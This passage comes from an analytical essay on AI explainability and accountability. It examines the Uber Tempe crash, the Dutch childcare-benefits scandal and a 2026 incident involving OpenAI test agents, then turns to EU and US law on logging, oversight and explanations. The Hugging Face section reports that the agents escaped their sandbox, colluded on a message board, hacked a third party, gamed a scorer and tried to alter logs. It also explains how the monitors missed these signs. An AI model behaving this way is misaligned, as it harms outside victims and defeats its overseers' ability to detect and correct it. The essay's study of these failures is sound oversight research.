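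Such checks worked when supervisors made them. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. But it usually checked them only after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. In effect, Uber applied the argument from failure to supervising its own staff, so it discovered her habit only after it had led to a death.

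The most useful facts about the Tempe crash were how the software handled a change in an object's label, what it assumed about pedestrians, which safety systems were off, and where operators were looking. The crash is therefore good evidence for transparency before a failure, but not for explaining each output.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards childcare costs. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model the office used to score applications for their risk of inaccuracy. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and a disproportionate number belonged to ethnic minorities. The government resigned over the scandal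 in January 2021.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported, citing Amnesty's findings. The Dutch data protection authority had already concluded in 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was discriminatory. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show why a score was high. Like Herbert with the biased hiring system, the official could not see that the applicant's citizenship was part of the reason.

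The parents the tax office had accused spent years asking for explanations. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the office's harsh treatment of 232 families. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions, and in 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public. When some parents received their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages, so the parents couldn't read the office's records of what it had done.

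Most of what the parents needed to know concerned their own cases rather than the model. A mother who had to repay a year of benefits needed to know which document was missing or which payment the office thought she had not made, and only the officials handling her case could tell her. With a perfect explanation of her risk score, she would have known why they picked her file. That could help her show discrimination, but not prove that she had paid the childcare agency.

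Much of the harm came from the law and from how officials and judges applied it. For years, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's benefit even when a parent had made a small mistake, and the highest administrative court accepted this strict reading until October 2019. The parliamentary committee criticised the legislature and the courts as well as the tax office. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, and they did not need a risk score to do this. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal in its FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021).

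An example with invented figures shows how the model and the law could combine. Suppose a family received €10,000 in a year and underpaid its own share of the costs by €100. A bias in the model raises the family's chance of being investigated from 5% to 10%, and investigators always find the shortfall. The bias then raises the family's expected loss from €5 to €10 if the tax office reclaims only the €100, but from €500 to €1,000 if it reclaims the full €10,000.

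Removing the bias would then save this family €500 on average, while a proportionate rule would save it €990 even with the bias in place. The existing rule does more harm than the bias, but it also makes the bias a hundred times as costly, so there is no simple way to say what share of the harm came from the model. Even a rough answer would require knowing how many families were investigated because of their scores rather than a tip or a suspicion about their agency.

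The same information could have allowed someone to intervene earlier against the discrimination. Anyone outside the office who saw the list of inputs could have objected to the question about citizenship before the model scored any applications. This makes the case easier than Amsterdam's, where officials found the bias only by comparing mistakes across groups. Telling reviewers that nationality had raised a score would have been a weaker safeguard, because while some would have objected, others might have taken it as confirmation that the family was suspect.

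Transparency about the repayments would not have been enough. Parents and the courts already knew that the office was demanding everything back. Parents lacked contestability, because the strict reading of the law left them little chance of winning an argument that full repayment was disproportionate. The wider practice of data-driven fraud profiling also continued after the scandal. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

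### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in closed environments, separate from one another and from the internet. Agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and a way to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and 700 worked on the attack.

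Hugging Face, the victim, asked the first questions. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, worried about whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three of their staff worked at OpenAI for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This report and OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

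### What the agents were trying to do

An agent's motive here means the goal that best explains what it did and wrote. As evidence of motive, investigators had logs of what the agents did and in what order. They also had the agents' messages, more than 70,000 according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), in which the agents shared tools and findings, and their chains of thought, which often included reasons. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes an agent that refused to take part at all after writing that another agent's activity was malicious. From the outside, that agent would have looked the same as one that had never found the message board.

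All the accounts agree that the agents were trying to succeed in the test, not to harm Hugging Face. They differ on what the agents wanted from the break-in. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI's report also says they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

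Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives a good reason to prefer METR's account. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents that only needed answers would have had less reason to continue. OpenAI's report partly supports this account, since it describes attempts to hide cheating from the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because keeping solutions off the internet would stop an agent that is looking for answers, but not one that already has a way to cheat and wants to avoid detection.

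The chains of thought are fairly strong evidence on this point because they were incriminating. Innocent-looking ones would have been much weaker evidence. OpenAI says the models wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and that it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

Task statistics support the same conclusion without relying on what the agents wrote about themselves. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also worked longer on hard tasks, which gave them more time to find the board, so both difficulty and time contributed to the difference.

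OpenAI went back to its training records to find out where the behaviour came from. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild software that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during training, which logs of the attack alone could not have shown.

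### How OpenAI found out

Nobody detected the attack by reading the agents' reasoning. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, a security tool raised an alarm about separate unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already cancelled some in response to the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

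There had been earlier chances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's report dates three of them:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
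- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it with new restrictions, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The June warning came two weeks before the break-in. The people who received it knew that agents were communicating through an improvised channel, and they had the authority to stop the test, but they don't seem to have understood what it meant. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the significance of the message board. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power but only part of the epistemic access they needed.

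An explanation might have made a difference here. Staff who saw only strange network traffic could take it for a side effect of testing hacking skills, but they would have had a much better reason to stop the test if they had also read that agents were recruiting one another to get around it. OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Before July, it had focused this monitoring on staff use of coding agents rather than on research tests like this one.

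That claim is plausible, since the agents wrote so openly, but OpenAI made it with hindsight. Its monitors now look for behaviour that the company has already studied, and it gave no figure for false alarms with the claim. An alert also prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, as the decision of 27 June showed, so OpenAI's change to how staff respond to alerts may be the more important one. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so they no longer need to understand what an agent is doing before they stop it.

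Some preventive measures would have needed no explanation either. The July tests ran without the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product. In early experiments, OpenAI found that adding them cut the rate at which the models tried to break into systems outside the test by more than 99%.

OpenAI's report explains the agents' behavior better than the company's. It does not give the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue in June, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The outside investigators could not supply the missing explanation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a longer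 period that starts on 26 June. Both periods exclude the signs in May and the detection on 19 July.

### How the investigations compare

The NTSB studied Uber's staffing, training, drug tests and supervision as closely as it studied the machine, and this produced some of its most useful findings. It could do so because Congress gave it the authority. METR and Redwood Research worked by invitation and within limits that OpenAI set, although they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they note. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to this difference and asked for "NTSB-level access". The objection is fair, but speed also matters. OpenAI's models were changing within months, so a report that took 20 months would have described a system that nobody used any more.

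Investigators rarely needed to know how a model had computed a particular output. In Tempe, they needed a record of labels and positions, like the flight recorder that Winfield and Jirotka proposed for robots. In the Netherlands, they could learn most of what they needed from the list of inputs and the rule on repayments. The Hugging Face investigation relied most on the system's own reasons, because the agents chose their own steps and nobody could tell what those steps were for from a list alone.

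Some of OpenAI's agents also tried to alter their outputs and message logs, a problem the other investigations did not have. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Before agents start work, anyone who wants to investigate them later has to arrange to store the records where the agents can't reach them.

The time available to intervene ranged from a few seconds for the operator in Tempe to weeks for OpenAI's staff and years for Dutch officials. A reason that arrives with each output is useless to someone with only seconds to act, but could be valuable to someone with weeks. The Dutch tax office had years to explain itself, and parents still could not get it to change course.

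### Failures that nobody investigates

In these cases, people demanded explanations after the failures, and the explanations led to reforms. This doesn't show that explanations matter mainly after failures, because investigators write reports only about failures that come to light. The reports can't show how often people used the same kind of information to prevent one.

Suppose 100 AI projects each have a dangerous flaw. In 50 of them, staff read the logs, and 40 of those teams find the flaw and fix it before it does harm. The other 60 projects fail, and investigators write a report on each one. All 60 reports describe people who learned too late what was wrong. Someone who read only the reports would find no case where transparency prevented harm, even though it did in 80% of the projects where staff read the logs.

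Many failures also go unnoticed. A death in the street or a break-in at a well-known company is hard to miss, but OpenAI connected itself to the Hugging Face attack only because another alarm went off and a victim compared notes. The Dutch scandal became public because parents, journalists and politicians persisted. Nobody will investigate a loan refused over a debt the applicant had already repaid unless she discovers the mistake. Laws that require companies to report incidents reveal more failures, but only those the companies notice. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". If agents get better at hiding what they do, future reports will cover an even less typical set of failures.

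Case reports can also make the argument from control look stronger than it is. After a disaster, the ignored warnings look obvious because investigators trace events backwards from the harm. They seldom count how often the same warning was followed by no harm. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule, and none of them had killed anyone. If OpenAI's staff receive 200 alarms a year like the one on 27 June, and one of them precedes an attack, a policy of always stopping means 199 unnecessary interruptions. That may well be worth it for agents that can break into other companies' systems, but the decision depends on the number of false alarms, which a report on a single attack does not include.

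## What the law requires before and after a decision

The investigators of the Tempe crash and the Hugging Face attack could use only the records that somebody had kept. Lawmakers who want such records have to require them before anything goes wrong. They also have to decide who may demand an explanation, and whether that person must first show that an error occurred. The rules differ by the stage of a system's use, and between Europe and the United States.

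### Duties before and during use

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include models that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's model would qualify. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, such as the algorithm in Robbins's example that flags suspicious card payments. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, so a bank that uses a model it built has both sets of duties.

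Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace situations in which a system creates a risk and monitor how it works in use. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, although banks keep them under the record-keeping rules of financial law. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, Article 12 lists items to record, including the input that led to a match. It has no such list for credit models, so a bank might think it enough to log the score of 31% without the £15,000 debt that went into it.

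Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that create risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must describe the system's technical means of explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose model has no such means doesn't obviously break the rule, as long as the deployer can still interpret the output.

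Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
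- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These articles reflect the argument from control, because they apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. The logging requirement also reflects the argument from failure, since an investigator needs logs afterwards. The articles resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, although no statute can make an overseer want to reduce risks. But they don't clearly require an explanation of each output. A loan officer who knew the model's typical errors, could look up an applicant's records and had the power to reverse a refusal might satisfy Article 14 without knowing why the model gave that applicant a score of 31%.

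None of these three articles binds the bank yet. They were due to apply to credit models from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses dated 20 November, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as credit, recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because technical standards were late, but the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

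Systems in use before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a model in November 2027 and makes no significant change to its design could use it for years without having to meet Articles 12 to 14. This gives lenders a reason to keep old models.

### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Some critics think rules like Article 14 can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, because the policies assume that they can, governments find it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Officials can respond to worries about an algorithm by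 pointing out that a person has the final say, and if the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

Suppose a welfare office wants to use an algorithm that wrongly cuts off one in five families it assesses. Nobody would accept this if the algorithm decided alone, so the office has caseworkers review each decision. If they approve 95% of the wrong decisions and never overturn a right one, the error rate falls only from 20% to 19%. The review lets the office use a bad algorithm but protects few of the families the algorithm would wrongly cut off.

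The experiments on overseers give Green's first point a good deal of support, since people often followed wrong advice and explanations helped only under particular conditions. His objection also remains relevant. Spatola wrote in May 2026 that a "human in the loop" was quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, in both the White House's national framework and state legislation.

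Allegheny's call workers did catch wrong scores, which shows that some people can oversee an algorithm, but not that a legal requirement will produce such people. A better defense of the AI Act is that Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore not a substitute for a good system, and a bank could not lawfully excuse an inaccurate model by pointing to the loan officer. However, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves room for argument about how good the model must be.

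The best reply draws on Green's proposal. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work, and get public approval before it starts using the algorithm. The law could adopt this and still keep overseers, letting oversight count in a system's favour only after tests with real overseers had measured how many wrong outputs they correct and how many right ones they overturn. The welfare office would fail such a test and would have to defend its algorithm on the accuracy of its outputs without oversight.

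Overseers would still be needed to correct errors in individual cases, such as the woman's repaid loan, which approval in advance can't do. On this reply, Green is still right about policies that simply assume oversight works. Article 14 is partly open to the same criticism, because it requires systems that people can oversee effectively but doesn't expressly require a bank to show that its own officers catch errors.

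### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender must give reasons it actually considered, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It could therefore cite too much debt for her income without mentioning £15,000.

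A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, fills part of this gap. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents. The woman with the repaid loan could find the error that way if it was in the bureau's report rather than the bank's own files.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to explain. An agency can easily drop its own interpretations, and the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and it remains in force. It applies whether a clerk or a neural network refused the loan, which is how Robbins thinks a duty to explain should work.

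The main rights in this area under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depend on automation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a lender relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can still give her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Article 15 lets her obtain her data and "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 also require lenders to provide that information without being asked, in connection with collecting her data, so some of it should reach her before the decision.

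Green points out a loophole in the word "solely". A bank could have a clerk approve every refusal and then claim the decisions are not fully automated. A 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA narrowed this loophole by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it. The woman's bank refuses everyone above 25%, so its score would count as such a decision even though a clerk passes on the result. If an officer really weighed each application, the decision might fall outside Article 22.

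The AI Act has a broader test. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, a system for employment decisions can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision, depending on how much the system actually influences it.

### The ruling on credit scores

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave an important ruling on what "meaningful information" must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave CK suggested that her credit was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight.

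In October 2019 an Austrian court decided that this did not explain her score. The city authority responsible for enforcing the decision refused, saying the agency had already told her enough. CK went back to court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

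In February 2025, the Court of Justice took a different approach and held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let them see which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the duty applies even when the company's calculation is complicated. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had recommended this kind of explanation, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

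The judges apply a version of the argument from control to the person affected by the decision instead of the overseer. People have a right to express their point of view and contest an automated decision, and they cannot do this properly unless they first understand the reasons for the decision. They do not have to show that the decision was wrong.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much of it the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. This review partly addresses the Austrian court's concern that a company could give a false explanation and nobody would be able to tell. However, the applicant still has to bring a case. CK was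 still in court more than five years after the 2019 decision in her favour, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### What the bank would have to tell the woman

Assume that the woman's bank is subject to EU law. (The ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.) Suppose also that its model is simple enough that, once her other details are fixed, it comes down to this formula:

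risk = 1 / (1 + exp(1.55 − 0.05*D*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *D* is her debt in thousands of pounds. With *D* = 15 the risk is 31%, and with *D* = 9 it is 25%. The bank could send her this formula and every number in it would be correct. But to find out how much debt would have been acceptable, she would have to know that the bank's limit is 25%, set the formula equal to it, and solve for *D* with a logarithm. The formula also doesn't tell her which value of *D* the bank used. A neural network's formula could have millions of terms instead of two.

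A letter that met the standard might tell her that the bank used her income of £30,000, recorded debts of £15,000, a missed payment and her steady job. It would also explain that her debts did most to raise her estimated risk to 31%, above the bank's limit of 25%, and that the bank would have accepted her if her debts had been £9,000 and everything else the same.

The debt figure matters as much as the counterfactual. If the bank wrote only that she needed £6,000 less debt, she might subtract this from the £9,000 she actually owes and conclude that she had to get down to £3,000. Once she sees that the bank recorded her debt as £15,000, she can tell that the record is wrong, have the bank correct it, and contest the refusal. The judges treated the right to check one's data as separate from the right to an explanation, so she would do well to request a copy of her data too.

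Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear account of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it should mainly help people who fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a human made the decision.

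Article 86's effective date is uncertain. Going by the dates that Legal 500 gives, the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk.

### Refusals that are not mistakes

A refusal is adverse for the applicant even if it is correct. The US notice requirement, the GDPR and Article 86 all give rights to people who have received an unwelcome decision, without requiring them to show that it was mistaken. Although people use these rules after a decision, the rules therefore cover correct decisions as well as failures.

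They also address Robbins's question of how an applicant could know there was an explanation to demand. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people a year, and 20 of the refusals are based on false records. If each letter giving reasons costs £1, the bank spends £50 for every false record that a letter might expose. The bank can't write only to those 20 people because it doesn't know who they are. Some of the other 980 may also use the reasons to improve their next application.

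Credit law lets the woman see the reasons first and look for an error afterwards. US law usually works in the opposite order, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe it. Two of their three conditions for owing an explanation are that the decision affected someone else and that knowing about an error would be useful. These correspond to the rules on standing, which allow people to sue only over an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The third condition, a reason to suspect an error, corresponds to the rule that the person complaining must produce evidence of a mistake or wrongdoing before the other side has to offer an innocent explanation or concede the error. The woman has no such evidence, so under that rule the bank would never have to explain its decision.

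US law departs from the pattern in other ways. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must explain it so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake. A jury never has to explain why it believed a witness, partly because jurors who had to justify themselves might favour popular verdicts over correct ones. In employment and housing, decision-makers can be required to explain themselves solely because statistics show that their decisions disproportionately exclude people of one race or gender. A government agency must publicly explain a new policy when it adopts it, but courts then usually presume that the agency's individual decisions are correct. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute such differences to the nature of the decision, social norms, costs and benefits, and some historical accident.

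They recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to provide explanations wherever the law would require them from a person, so that organisations cannot use software to avoid accountability. They also point out that an AI system keeps no information about its decisions unless someone has designed it to, whereas a doctor who never wrote down the reasons for a diagnosis can usually still give them if a patient sues.

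### Duties after harm

The AI Act's rule on serious incidents, Article 73, comes closest to the argument from failure. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must report it to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread incident or one that disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

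Article 73 would rarely help someone like the woman. One refusal based on a false debt figure would hardly count as a serious incident. A credit model that discriminated by race might, but the reporting deadline would start only once the provider knew about it. Both Article 73 and Article 86 depend on the classification of high-risk systems, so the uncertainty over when Article 86 takes effect also applies to Article 73.

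The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues use US product liability as an example of law that can work without an explanation of how a decision was made. Someone hurt by a badly designed product can win damages without showing how the manufacturer chose that design. But if the product is an opaque AI system, the victim may be unable to show that it was defective. The directive addresses this problem in two ways.

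The first is disclosure. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand, while protecting trade secrets.

The second is a set of presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
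- the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the product's technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its role in the damage, the claimant only has to show that the defect or its role is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

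Suppose a manufacturer sold the public a car with software like Uber's, and the car hit someone who was walking steadily across a road. The victim would not have to explain why the software kept reclassifying her. She could ask for the logs, and if the manufacturer had them but refused to hand them over, the court would presume a defect. A manufacturer that had kept no logs would find it hard to rebut a presumption made on other grounds. So although the directive applies only after harm, it gives companies a financial reason to keep records and make their systems explainable from the start.

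The directive would not help the woman the bank refused, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The woman could claim compensation under the GDPR if the bank's use of the false record broke that law and caused her loss, but first she would have to find out that the record was false.
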